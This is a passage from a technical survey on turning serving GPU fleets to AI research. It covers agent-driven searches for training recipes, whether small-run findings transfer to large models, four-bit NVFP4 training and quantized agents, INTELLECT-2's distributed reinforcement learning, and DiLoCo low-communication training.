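| 1 billion parameters | 20 billion | 8 hours |
| 8 billion | 160 billion | 22 days |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 4.7 years |

(The 70B model would not fit on the eight H100s, so its figure shows only the amount of arithmetic.)

Post-training usually takes far fewer tokens than pretraining. Training the 8B model on 100 million tokens would take about 20 minutes, and the 70B model about three hours, excluding the time to generate any rollouts. On a single server, pretraining experiments are therefore limited mostly by time, and post-training experiments mostly by memory.

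### Hundreds of ideas for pretraining and post-training

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, tested both kinds of experiment. Language models proposed ideas in plain English, turned them into code and ran them as experiments. After each round, the models saw the results and proposed new ideas, some combining earlier successes and others trying something different.

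The pretraining task tested each idea by training a 124-million-parameter model for 25 minutes on eight GPUs, with 80 ideas per round. The best recipe, from Claude Opus 4.5, changed the architecture and settings and averaged the weights from different points in training. It reached the target quality in 19.7 minutes on eight H100s, compared with 35.9 minutes for the baseline. Human competitors in a public contest had already cut the time to 2.1 minutes, so the search started from a weak baseline and missed most of the possible speedup.

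In the post-training experiments, testing each idea took only one GPU. The models tried to improve the reinforcement-learning algorithm GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that solves mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford course that had set the same task. The best method, from Claude Sonnet 4.5, simplified GRPO by dropping two safeguards that limit how far a single update can move the model. It also used carefully tuned settings.

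Ten rounds of the pretraining search make 800 ideas, or about 2,700 GPU-hours of training:

800 × 8 × 25 / 60 = 2,667.

DeepSeek's serving fleet has about 9,840 spare GPU-hours a day, enough for more than three such searches daily. In another experiment, Si and colleagues used up to 1,024 GPUs in parallel, divided into 128 separate groups of eight. Ordinary eight-GPU servers could do this even with a poor network between them.

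But more GPUs did not always produce better ideas. The 1,024-GPU experiment used reinforcement learning to teach a model to propose better changes. The average result improved but the best one did not, because the model learned to repeat safe ideas. Versions of the same two simple ideas made up 51 of 128 proposals at the start and 119 by the end. In the ordinary search, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped finding better recipes early, while Opus 4.5 kept finding them.

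### Do findings from small runs hold for large models?

Si and colleagues did not test whether their winning ideas work at a larger scale, and they warn that the ideas may not. If they don't, thousands of small experiments on serving GPUs could be of little use. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, which compares 18 models on the 124-million-parameter task, also does not express strong confidence that the methods the models found would scale.

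There are good reasons to doubt that these results carry over to larger models. A five-minute limit favours changes that help early in training. In SkyPilot's run, models with ten or more layers crashed or scored worse because they completed too few training steps. Most large language models have many more layers than that. The best settings can also depend on size. Karpathy had tuned nanochat's batch size, the number of tokens per training step, on a 12-layer model. Doubling it for a 26-layer model cut the time to reach the quality of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, from 2.91 hours to 2.76.

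*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) reports cases where a setting's effect reversed from one model to the next. An agent developed image classifiers, starting with a 5.8-million-parameter model and moving on to one of 22 million. Mixup, a technique that blends training images, made the small model worse by 0.68 percentage points but improved the larger one by 0.77. The paper attributes the reversal to the number of image categories, which also rose, from 10 to 100. The agent had carried its old settings over and rechecked them only after a person told it to. The case is better evidence against trusting old settings on a new task than against using small models for experiments.

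The most direct evidence for transfer comes from autoresearch itself. Karpathy ran a private version on a 12-layer model and applied the resulting changes to a 24-layer one. The time to reach GPT-2's quality fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Nanochat calculates most settings from the number of layers, partly because of the earlier trouble with the batch size, so it was well suited to this kind of transfer.

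In *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), each candidate usually trains for ten minutes, but some of the winners also trained for an hour. One program took 30 minutes to reach a quality that the reference program took 45.8 minutes to reach. Its advantage lasted well beyond the ten-minute limit under which an agent had selected it, though the paper calls such transfer "substantial but not indefinite".

Muon worked across a much larger increase in model size. It first appeared in the public contest to train a 124-million-parameter model, and Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, later used a modified version to train Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. But Muon is one success picked from many small improvements, so a lab can't tell from it how often to expect another.

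Small runs seem good enough to select candidates, but not to settle whether a change belongs in a large model. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) explains why more small runs cannot settle this either. Researchers can train models of several sizes and extrapolate, for example to find how the best learning rate falls as models grow. But they can only assume the extrapolation holds at the next size until somebody trains a model of that size.

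Larger models still need a separate test. In *A-Evolve-Training* (2026), an agent worked on the post-training of a 30-billion-parameter model. The agent raised the score on its own development test by adding data for the subject that looked weakest, but these gains eventually stopped carrying over to the external target. It then had to look for changes that improved the target even when they lowered its development score.

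Labs need more runs because results vary randomly from one run to the next. Karpathy ran one nanochat recipe seven times and got benchmark scores from 0.251 to 0.268. Three of the seven fell below the GPT-2 threshold of 0.2565. Prime Intellect accepts a record only after eight training runs with different random seeds. A serving fleet suits these repeated runs because each can run on a separate server.

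### Experiments that need a connected cluster

Some experiments still need many servers connected by a fast network. Pretraining runs that confirm findings from small models on larger ones are an example. Finishing the 8B run in a day instead of 22 would take about 22 servers of eight H100s, all training the same model. Full training also needs multiple servers when a model doesn't fit into one scale-up domain, which on eight-GPU servers is the case for most models above roughly 40 to 70 billion parameters. So does research on large-scale training itself, such as studying new ways to divide a model among servers or faults that appear only after weeks of training on thousands of GPUs.

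These experiments are few, but they use a large part of the compute. If a lab tests an idea at four sizes, and each run uses ten times as much compute as the one before, the last run uses 90% of the total. Modal's agent followed a similar pattern on a much smaller scale. Its exploration phase included 68 experiments, more than half of the total, but used 14 of the 238 GPU-hours.

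## Four-bit number formats: Nvidia's NVFP4 training run

The training estimates so far assume sixteen-bit arithmetic, but newer serving chips get much of their speed from four-bit arithmetic. Companies also often serve models from four-bit copies. A company switching such a fleet to research needs to know whether chips built for four-bit arithmetic can train a model, and whether a model served in four bits is good enough to do research. The questions are largely separate, because storing weights in four bits does not require four-bit arithmetic.

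The H100 cannot multiply four-bit numbers, but it can store weights in four bits and convert them to sixteen just before using them. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report on an open model with 550 billion weights, compares this method with ordinary eight-bit serving on eight H100s. The eight-bit weights leave about 10 gibibytes free on each GPU, and the four-bit weights leave about 40. The extra memory allows larger batches, so the four-bit version was at least as fast as the eight-bit one across the range that mattered to Nvidia, even though the chip does eight-bit arithmetic faster than sixteen-bit.

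### How a four-bit format works

Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs support two main four-bit formats, MXFP4 and NVFP4. In both, each number can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these. Weights and gradients rarely fall in that range, so the chip divides a block of neighbouring numbers by a shared scale and rounds the results. It multiplies by the scale afterwards.

MXFP4, an open industry standard, has blocks of 32 numbers, and each block's scale must be a power of two. NVFP4, Nvidia's own format, has blocks of 16 and an eight-bit scale that can take values between the powers of two. NVFP4 also has a 32-bit scale for the whole table of numbers, which keeps the block scales within range.

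Suppose the largest number in a block is 3.4. The ideal scale would turn it into 6, the top of the range:

3.4 / 6 = 0.567.

MXFP4 has to round this to 0.5 or 1. A scale of 0.5 would push 3.4 beyond the top of the range, so Nvidia rounds up to 1. NVFP4 can use 0.5625. (The example leaves out the scale for the whole table.)

| Original number | After MXFP4, scale 1 | After NVFP4, scale 0.5625 |
|---|---|---|
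| 3.4 | 3 | 3.38 |
| 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.69 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.84 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.28 |

This block is an unusually bad case for MXFP4, because after scaling none of its numbers is large enough to round to 4 or 6. NVFP4 is more accurate but uses slightly more memory, averaging 4.5 bits per number with scales included, compared with 4.25 for MXFP4.

### Training 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens

Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4, a four-bit format. As a baseline, Nvidia trained the same model in FP8, the eight-bit format DeepSeek had used for V3.

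The run used NVFP4 only for the large matrix multiplications in most of the model's linear layers. The attention calculation, the normalization steps and the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back stayed at 16 or 32 bits. So did the linear layers in the first two and last eight of the model's 62 blocks, which make up 16% of all the linear layers. The optimizer kept its copy of the weights, its running averages and the gradients at 32 bits.

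When Nvidia used four-bit numbers in every linear layer, training diverged, meaning the error grew instead of shrinking. The last layers were the most sensitive, so Nvidia kept them at higher precision. It also used three other techniques, and removing any of those three made the 12B model worse.

*Stochastic rounding* deals with gradients that are small compared with the gaps between four-bit values. If a scaled gradient is 0.1, ordinary rounding turns it into 0, and the model never learns from it. Stochastic rounding turns it into 0.5 one time in five and 0 otherwise, so the average is still 0.1. This helps only with gradients. When Nvidia rounded weights or activations this way in a smaller model, training diverged.

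*Random Hadamard transforms* deal with outliers. One very large number in a block forces a large scale, and the other numbers then round to 0. The transform replaces the numbers with sums and differences of each other, which spreads the outlier out. For a pair, 8 and 0 become

(8 + 0) / √2 = 5.7 and (8 − 0) / √2 = 5.7.

Nvidia transformed numbers in groups of sixteen, with random sign changes. Applying the same transform to both inputs of a multiplication leaves the product unchanged apart from rounding. Nvidia used the transform only when calculating weight gradients.

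*Two-dimensional scaling* keeps each weight's rounded value the same in the forward and backward passes. The forward pass reads the table of weights by rows, and the backward pass reads it by columns. If each block of 16 numbers along a row or column had its own scale, the same weight could round to different values in the two passes, and the gradients would be for a slightly different model. Nvidia therefore used a single scale for each 16-by-16 square of weights in both passes.

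For most of the run, the model's loss, its average prediction error on new text, was less than 1% above the FP8 baseline. The gap grew to slightly over 1.5% at the end. Most test scores hardly differed. The four-bit model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, compared with 62.62% for the baseline, and 86.9% in mathematics, compared with 86.2%. Only its programming score was clearly lower, at 56.7% compared with 59.5%, and Nvidia suspects measurement noise. When Nvidia switched to sixteen-bit arithmetic for the last 18% of training, the gap in loss disappeared. Switching only the forward pass during that period, about 6% of the run's computation, reduced the gap from 1.5% to 0.5%.

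In a test, an 8B model needed 36% more training tokens to reach the same loss in MXFP4 than in NVFP4.

A gap of 1.5% is small for a finished model but large for a research experiment, because SkyPilot's agent lowered its score by only 2.9% in 910 experiments. A researcher comparing two ideas in four-bit training should therefore run both in the same format, and would still have to check that the better one is also better at sixteen bits. Results from small models also may not hold for larger ones. The size of the Hadamard transform made virtually no difference at 1.2 billion parameters, but a smaller transform clearly raised the loss at 12 billion.

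### Larger runs in 2026

By June 2026 Nvidia had used nearly the same method to train a much larger model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, on 20 trillion tokens. Nemotron 3 Ultra is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 55 billion of its 550 billion weights for each token. A second full run in BF16, a sixteen-bit format, would have been very expensive, so Nvidia copied the partly trained model at three points and trained each copy on another 74 billion tokens in BF16. The NVFP4 run's loss was on average less than 0.4% higher than that of the BF16 copies. This comparison is only a proxy for a full BF16 run, because the copies started from weights produced by four-bit training.

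Training diverged twice. The divergence after about 8 trillion tokens came from a loss of precision outside the four-bit calculations. To send less data between GPUs, Nvidia had switched from 32-bit to 16-bit (BF16) sums for the output layer's gradients. Some contributions had a weight of only 0.05, and BF16 has too few digits to add something that small to a much larger sum accurately. Nvidia solved the problem by going back to an earlier checkpoint and to 32-bit sums.

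Nvidia never found the cause of the other divergence, at about 16 trillion tokens. A BF16 copy diverged in the same way, which suggests that four-bit arithmetic wasn't the cause, although damage from earlier in the run could have carried over. Nvidia got past the divergence by starting to lower the learning rate earlier and shortening the run to 20 trillion tokens.

*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), which describes a smaller model in the same family, reports an experiment with higher precision near the end of training. Switching to eight-bit training at 19 trillion tokens improved the loss but did not improve any test scores, so Nvidia kept NVFP4 for the entire run. Four-bit pretraining works at large scale, at least for a company that also makes the chips and the software.

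### Why the peak speed is misleading

According to Nvidia's 2025 paper, the GB300 does eight-bit arithmetic twice as fast as sixteen-bit arithmetic, and four-bit arithmetic six times as fast as sixteen-bit. The slightly older GB200 has the same eight-bit speedup, but does four-bit arithmetic only four times as fast as sixteen-bit.

Actual training speeds up far less. *Dory1.0-4B* (Fishman, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an Nvidia model with 4 billion parameters that was trained in NVFP4 for its first 4.5 trillion tokens. The whole training process ran only about 20% faster than in BF16.

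Four-bit arithmetic speeds up only part of the work. If *f* is the share of sixteen-bit training time that goes to multiplications the GB300 can do six times as fast, then

speedup = 1 / (1 − *f* + *f* / 6).

At *f* = 80%, training would be 3 times as fast. A speedup of 1.2 corresponds to an *f* of 20%. The real share was probably larger, because converting the numbers to four bits used up some of the gain. To convert a table, the chip has to find its largest number, which takes an extra pass through memory, and then scale, transform and round all the numbers. Larger models may do better because big multiplications take up more of their training time. If a GB300 fleet got the speedup Fishman and colleagues measured, an estimate of its training capacity based on its four-bit peak would be too high by a factor of five (6 / 1.2).

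Nor does four-bit training save memory where a small fleet needs it most. Fishman and colleagues kept the weights at sixteen bits, and a second copy of the weights, both running averages and the gradients at 32:

2 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 18 bytes per parameter.

This is slightly more than the usual rule of thumb of 16 bytes per parameter for sixteen-bit training, so the largest model that fits on a server stays about the same.

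A GB300 can still train in sixteen or eight bits, and its fungibility compared with a research cluster of GB300s is near 100%. But counting all of a fleet's four-bit operations as available for training would overstate its training capacity.

### How well four-bit agents work

Agents, evaluations and rollouts do not need training arithmetic, so for them the question is how much ability a model loses in its four-bit copy. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* compares the two versions on long tasks with tools:

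| Benchmark | Task | BF16 score | NVFP4 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | Jobs on a computer's command line | 56.4 | 53.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 70.7 | 69.5 |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | The same in several programming languages | 67.7 | 69.1 |
| GDPVal | Office and professional work | 46.7 | 47.9 |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts on the web | 44.4 | 41.4 |

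Across these and three other agent benchmarks, the four-bit copy scored about 0.6 points lower on average. Some of the differences may be due to noise or to different versions of the serving software. Nvidia converted only the routed experts, which hold most of the weights, to four bits and kept the rest at eight or sixteen, so the copy averages 5.03 bits per weight. In an earlier test, lowering the average to 4.85 bits reduced the score on a long-document benchmark by 2.4 points and had almost no effect on other benchmarks. Research agents also work with long contexts, so they may also lose accuracy at lower precision.

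In a separate comparison on five question-answering benchmarks, the four-bit copy generated 4 to 9% more tokens per answer than the original. The extra tokens slightly reduce the speed gained from quantization.

Results for other models are similar. According to *NariQ* (2026), converting Qwen3.8-27B to NVFP4 changes its Terminal Bench score by no more than 1.6 points, and on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, the four-bit copy solves at least as many tasks as the original. Below four bits, existing quantized models still do well on short tasks but not on long ones. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) cites less favourable results from Dong and colleagues, in which four-bit models lost 1 to 3% on planning workflows and using tools, but 10 to 15% on realistic applications.

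Quantization can also cause problems that don't show up in final scores. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) examined individual steps in τ²-bench, where an agent completes tasks by calling tools over many turns. After quantization to four bits, the final score barely changed, but the share of the agent's calls that went to nonexistent tools rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. The benchmark allows ten failed calls per task, and the quantized agent recovered from each error as reliably as the original did, so the extra errors rarely affected the result. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) likewise found that four-bit programming agents can keep their accuracy while solving problems differently and failing in different ways.

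Calling a tool that doesn't exist wastes a few seconds, but a wrong setting in a training script can waste hours on eight GPUs before anyone notices. No benchmark here measures how often four-bit agents make the second kind of mistake. A lab could use the four-bit copy for routine work and the original model for designing expensive experiments. The original runs on the same hardware but leaves less memory for contexts.

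### When quantized rollouts feed a trainer

Reinforcement learning is more sensitive to low precision because the trainer calculates its updates from text generated by another copy of the model, and the calculation depends on how likely that text was. If the rollout machines use four-bit weights, their token probabilities differ slightly from the trainer's. Gholipour and colleagues warned that different software can cause this difference even when the weights are identical. Quantization makes it larger.

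The standard correction multiplies each token's contribution to the update by the ratio

trainer's probability / rollout copy's probability.

Suppose the rollout copy assigns a token probability 0.2, while the trainer assigns it 0.3. The token then appears two thirds as often in the rollouts as it should. The ratio of the trainer's probability to the rollout copy's is 1.5, so counting each appearance 1.5 times gives the right average (0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3).

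This works while the two copies nearly agree. If the rollout copy gives a token a probability of 0.01 and the trainer gives it 0.3, the ratio is 30, and that one token can dominate the update. Training code therefore caps the ratio, often at 2, which keeps the update stable but makes it incorrect on average. The ratio can't help with tokens the rollout copy never writes. Correcting each token separately also ignores whether the trainer would have written the text before it. The exact correction for a whole answer is the product of the ratios of all its tokens. Even if each ratio were only 1.001, the product over 10,000 tokens would be about 22,000, which is too large to be useful in practice.

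In *TRIAGE*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well the capped ratio works with NVFP4. They trained two Qwen3 models on mathematics problems, with answers of up to 20,480 tokens. Both the rollout software and the trainer's forward pass used four-bit arithmetic, so the mismatch came from differences between their four-bit calculations, not from a sixteen-bit trainer. The table gives average scores on five mathematics benchmarks.

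| Training method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 58.3% | 72.4% |
| NVFP4, no correction | 47.1%, then collapsed | 65.9%, then collapsed |
| NVFP4 with capped ratio | 50.8%, then collapsed | 63.2% |
| NVFP4 with TRIAGE | 58.5% | 71.0% |

The capped ratio delayed the 4B model's collapse but did not prevent it. The 30B model appeared stable through all 1,700 steps, but its final score was 9 points below BF16 and lower than the score at the last checkpoint before the uncorrected run collapsed.

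Li and colleagues attribute this to the direction of the updates. The ratio measures how far apart the two copies are, but not whether the next update will bring them closer together. If the trainer already gives a token a lower probability than the rollout copy does, and the token belongs to an answer that scored badly, training lowers its probability further and widens the gap. In the uncorrected runs, such updates became more common long before the average gap grew. By the end of the 4B run, the trainer's probability for one token in twenty was less than 10⁻¹⁸ times the rollout copy's, a ratio so small that it effectively removes those tokens from the update.

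TRIAGE looks for 64-token stretches where large gaps accumulate and scales down any updates there that would widen the gaps. Later in training, it also raises the trainer's probabilities in well-scored answers where they have fallen too low. It added less than 1% to the time of a training update. The tests used only models of up to 30 billion parameters and rollouts generated with the latest weights. Rollouts from borrowed serving GPUs can be several updates old, which makes the gap larger.

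Another approach is *quantization-aware training*. The trainer rounds the weights to four-bit values in its forward pass so that its probabilities resemble the rollout copy's. It still calculates at higher precision and applies the updates to the unrounded weights, so, as Li and colleagues point out, it gains no speed from four-bit hardware. This may be an advantage for a company with a mixed fleet, because H100s could do the training while GB300s generate the rollouts. The same technique can prepare a model for four-bit serving. Fishman and colleagues made their four-bit release with a variant that trains the quantized copy to imitate the original.

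A lab can also avoid the problem by generating rollouts in BF16 and accepting lower speed. With TRIAGE, NVFP4 produced rollouts up to 2.3 times as fast as BF16, but a complete training step was at most 1.3 times as fast, because the remaining time went to work such as sending weights and converting numbers. Unless the lab has already solved weight-update mismatch, a 30% speedup is a small gain for the problem it introduces.

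### Training from a four-bit copy

Four-bit weights are a poor starting point for further training because the gaps between the values they can take are much larger than the changes training makes. In a block with a scale of 0.01, the available values above 0.02 are 0.03, 0.04 and 0.06, so a weight of 0.02 has to rise by 0.005 before it rounds to 0.03. At a learning rate of 0.00001, which Fishman and colleagues used for fine-tuning, the Adam optimizer typically changes a weight by about 0.00001 per step. The weight would need about 500 steps in the same direction before it rounded to 0.03, and if the system stored only the rounded result after each step, the weight would stay at 0.02.

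A researcher can convert the weights to sixteen bits first, which makes room for small changes but doesn't restore the digits lost to rounding. Training then starts from a slightly worse model. If the results differ from earlier experiments on the original model, the researcher can't easily tell whether the new idea or the rounding caused the difference. Adapters avoid some of these problems by leaving the four-bit weights frozen, but they don't allow full training.

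A model trained in NVFP4 does not have this problem, since the optimizer keeps precise weights throughout. Fishman and colleagues switched from NVFP4 to BF16 partway through pretraining by doing an ordinary restart from a checkpoint. They later restarted from the weights alone, with a fresh optimizer state.

A company that developed its own model will normally have the original weights in storage, even if every serving machine holds only a four-bit copy. Nemotron 3 Ultra's weights take up about 1.1 terabytes in BF16. One server would take about 26 seconds to load them at the per-server read rate DeepSeek reported for its file system.

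## INTELLECT-2: reinforcement learning across scattered sites

A server can load new weights in seconds if the storage is in the same building. But companies usually spread their serving fleets over many data centres, partly to be near customers, and the links between those sites are much slower than the networks inside them. So the amount of research a fleet can do also depends on how often its sites have to exchange data.

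In 2025 Prime Intellect tested this for reinforcement learning, under harder conditions than a company would face with its own fleet. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes two weeks of training in which volunteers' machines in many places generated rollouts, while one central cluster made all the weight updates. Training started from QwQ-32B, Alibaba's open 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, and used 285,000 mathematics and programming problems with answers that a program can check. The volunteers' machines varied widely in speed, with complete H100 servers among the fastest, and could join or leave at any time.

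### One round of the loop

At the start of each round, the training cluster sent the new weights to relay servers in small pieces, so the volunteers' machines, called workers, could start downloading before a relay had the whole file. Sending 62 gigabytes to all the workers took 14 minutes on average, or about 590 megabits per second. Each worker then checked the file against a checksum. If the check failed, the worker waited for the next version, because a second download would probably arrive too late to be useful.

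The workers next generated 16 attempts at each of 256 problems, or 4,096 rollouts. They could not pick easy problems, because a formula determined each worker's problems from its address and the step number.

Prime Intellect also had to check that strangers had run the right model. Its method, TOPLOC, makes each worker store a compact fingerprint of the model's internal results every 32 tokens. A trusted machine processes the finished text in one prefill pass, up to 100 times faster than the worker generated it, and compares the fingerprints. Other checks catch workers that cut answers short to save computation. A company would not expect cheating on its own servers, but TOPLOC also detects quantized copies of a model, which a serving fleet could easily run by mistake.

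Finally, the training cluster used the accepted rollouts for eight optimizer steps of 512 rollouts each. As in DAPO, it kept requesting more rollouts until it had a full batch of problems whose rollouts had mixed scores.

### Training on slightly old rollouts

The training cluster did not wait for this sequence to finish. While the workers downloaded one version of the weights and generated text with it, the cluster trained on rollouts from earlier versions. Jaghouar and colleagues give times for two runs, one with short target lengths for the answers and one with longer ones:

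| Stage | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Send the weights | 14 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Generate and check a full batch | 22 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Total delay | 36 minutes | 43 minutes |
| One round of training, for comparison | 22 minutes | 21 minutes |

In the 43 minutes before a batch of long answers was ready, the cluster had time for two more rounds of training, so the answers came from weights about two rounds old. Gholipour and colleagues call this policy lag. The cluster needed a new batch every 21 minutes, but each batch took the workers 29 minutes, so the cluster could stay busy only if the workers overlapped successive batches. Jaghouar and colleagues report that the cluster was almost never idle.

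INTELLECT-2 reports a test, run before the main runs, of the effect of old weights on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With weights up to four steps old, the model's rewards rose just as they did in ordinary training. The test used a context of only 2,048 tokens, compared with up to 32,000 in the main runs.

The trainer did not correct for the age of the rollouts. It calculated token probabilities from its own weights at the start of each round, partly because the probabilities from the inference software were not numerically reliable. Larger models became unstable in preliminary tests, and Prime Intellect had to strictly limit the size of updates. But two 32-billion-parameter models based on the same pretrained model differed in stability, so old rollouts were probably not the main cause of the instability.

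### A small gain over the starting model

| Benchmark | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

The average gain is about half a point. Jaghouar and colleagues point out that QwQ-32B had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, which left little room for improvement. They also tried to teach the model to think for a requested number of tokens, but the runs were too short for it to learn this precisely. Without a matching run in a single data centre, nobody can tell whether spreading the training across sites made the result worse.

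In INTELLECT-2, inference took about 4.5 times as many operations as training, or 82% of the total. Its share of GPU time was probably even higher, because decoding makes poor use of the arithmetic units. Serving hardware could therefore do most of the computation in a run like this without doing any training.

### How long the weights take to arrive

Network speeds are in bits and model sizes in bytes, so

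seconds = gigabytes × 8 / gigabits per second.

This gives the following times for three models:

| Model and format | Size | At 10 gigabits per second | At 200 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters, sixteen-bit | 64 GB | 51 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| DeepSeek-V3, eight-bit | 671 GB | 9 minutes | 27 seconds |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, sixteen-bit | 1,100 GB | 15 minutes | 44 seconds |

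These are minimum times for a link that carries nothing else. Even so, a company with 10 gigabits per second between sites could send V3's weights faster than Prime Intellect sent a model with a twentieth as many parameters. Sending only the weights that changed, as ROSE does, would shorten the transfer further.

The rollouts are tiny by comparison. If all 4,096 had 10,000 tokens and each token took four bytes, the batch would total about 164 megabytes.

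Each site needs to receive the weights only once and can then copy them internally. *Laminar* (2025) reports copying a 72-billion-parameter model to 127 other machines in a cluster in under 1.6 seconds. That speed depends on the serving machines being on the fast internal network, and Wu and colleagues warn that rented machines in the same data centre as the trainer may have only the slower network meant for ordinary traffic.

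A slow transfer can also stop the rollouts, because the machines that generate them cannot use partly updated weights and stand idle until the transfer ends (*TensorHub*, 2026). A machine with enough main memory can avoid most of this idle time by downloading the new weights while it keeps generating with the old ones.

### What later systems kept and dropped

Like INTELLECT-2, *AuroraRL* (2026) uses a central trainer and scattered rollout machines, which include H100s, A100s and the cheaper L40s. It has one relay per region, and each relay also generates rollouts. It sends sparse updates over links of up to 10 gigabits per second and allows rollouts to be at most one step old, whereas INTELLECT-2 used a two-step lag.

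*ECHO-2* (2026) does not use the trusted relays. Each worker passes pieces of the model to the next as soon as they arrive. If the trainer can send 10 gigabits per second and each worker can handle one, ECHO-2 forms ten such chains. Jaghouar and colleagues decided against direct transfers between workers because volunteers would have seen each other's network addresses and could have attacked each other. This is much less of a concern inside one company's fleet.

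Prime Intellect's next model also kept trainer and inference machines separate. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes asynchronous training with old rollouts and adds in-flight weight updates, which let a machine switch to new weights partway through a rollout. Its infrastructure chapter has no section on relays or on checking strangers' work.

### Why ordinary training needs faster links

INTELLECT-2 sent weights once per round, each round took more than 20 minutes, and the system could tolerate a late delivery. Ordinary training has to exchange gradients at every optimizer step, and no site can continue until the exchange is complete.

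*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 72-billion-parameter model on groups of eight B200 GPUs connected by the public internet. A step took about 40 seconds of computing. The model's gradients would take up 144 gigabytes at sixteen bits each, and sending them at 10 gigabits per second would take 115 seconds. If the groups had exchanged them after every step without overlapping the transfer with other work, the GPUs would have computed for only about a quarter of the time. At 200 gigabits per second, the exchange would have taken about 6 seconds, and the GPUs would have computed for 87% of the time.

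A company with very fast links between buildings can therefore train the ordinary way. The online notes *multicluster training* describe how Google did this across data centres, keeping a complete copy of the model in each large group of TPUs.

### DiLoCo: many local steps, then one exchange

With slower links, the sites have to exchange data less often. The best-known method is Google's DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. Every site starts with the same weights and trains on its own share of the text for *H* steps without contacting the others. It then calculates how far each weight has moved:

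difference = weight before the local steps − weight after them.

The sites average their differences and treat the result as a gradient for a second, outer optimizer, which updates the shared weights. Suppose a weight starts at 1.00, and after 100 steps it is 0.94 at one site and 0.98 at the other. The differences are 0.06 and 0.02, and their average is 0.04, so plain averaging would set the shared weight to 0.96. DiLoCo's outer optimizer also uses momentum, which moves the weight further if earlier rounds moved it in the same direction. The sites then start the next round from the updated weights.

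DiLoCo cuts total traffic by a factor of *H*. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into parts and exchanges them in rotation while training continues. This spreads out the traffic, so the link can be slower.

The drawback is that the copies drift apart between exchanges. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) measured the effect on a small language model using perplexity, a measure of prediction error. On two machines, perplexity rose from 34.1 with ordinary training to 35.4 with 128 local steps and 36.4 with 512. On four machines, however, 128 local steps gave 33.3, slightly better than ordinary training. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites evidence that the method works better as models grow.

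DiLoCo requires each site to hold the complete training state, which for V3 fills at least a dozen servers. It therefore doesn't help if a single site is too small or too poorly connected to train the model.

### The largest runs so far

The first DiLoCo experiments used models of 60 to 400 million parameters, according to *Accelerating Sharded Data Parallelism at Scale with Federated Learning* (2026). By late 2024 Prime Intellect had trained INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters, on up to 14 servers. Covenant-72B is seven times as large, and training it on 1.1 trillion tokens took about a seventh as many operations as training V3.

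Lidin and colleagues had each group of GPUs train for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, and then exchange compressed differences. Each group sent 64 of every 4,096 values, rounded to two bits, and saved the rest to add to later rounds. An exchange took 70 seconds on average, so the GPUs spent 94.5% of the time computing, compared with 82.1% for INTELLECT-1.

The 70 seconds are hard to reconcile with the stated download limit of 500 megabits per second. Each group's compressed update is about 2 gigabytes, so with 20 groups, downloading the other 19 updates would take ten minutes at that speed. Either the limit applied to each GPU or the links were faster. Even with ten-minute exchanges, the GPUs would have spent two thirds of the time computing.

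The finished model, Covenant-72B, scored 67.1% on the knowledge test MMLU, compared with 65.5% for a 65-billion-parameter model that the LLM360 project trained in one cluster on 1.4 trillion tokens. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Covenant-72B scored lower, at 80.6% compared with 82.9%. The two models differ in their training data and methods, so these scores can't isolate the effect of distance.

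*DiLoCoX* (2025) presents a method for training models above 100 billion parameters and claims a 357-fold speedup. The number is so large mostly because ordinary training performs badly over slow links, and it can't be a speedup over a well-connected cluster.

Google has made better-controlled comparisons, though with smaller models. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest version of its method, in which sites no longer wait for each other. A central program on ordinary processors waits for a short grace period, then combines the updates it has received, giving more weight to sites that have processed more text. A 5-billion-parameter model trained this way on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8% on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1% for ordinary training, and 58.8% on image benchmarks, compared with 58.7%. After both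 models received identical further training, it was worse on a knowledge test (18.6% compared with 21.4%) but much better on mathematics (35.4% compared with 23.8%).

The largest example in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, a Google DeepMind post (Douillard 2026), is a 12-billion-parameter model trained across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronization. This is plausible because conventional training would send 24 gigabytes of sixteen-bit gradients at every step, which takes 38 to 96 seconds over such links.

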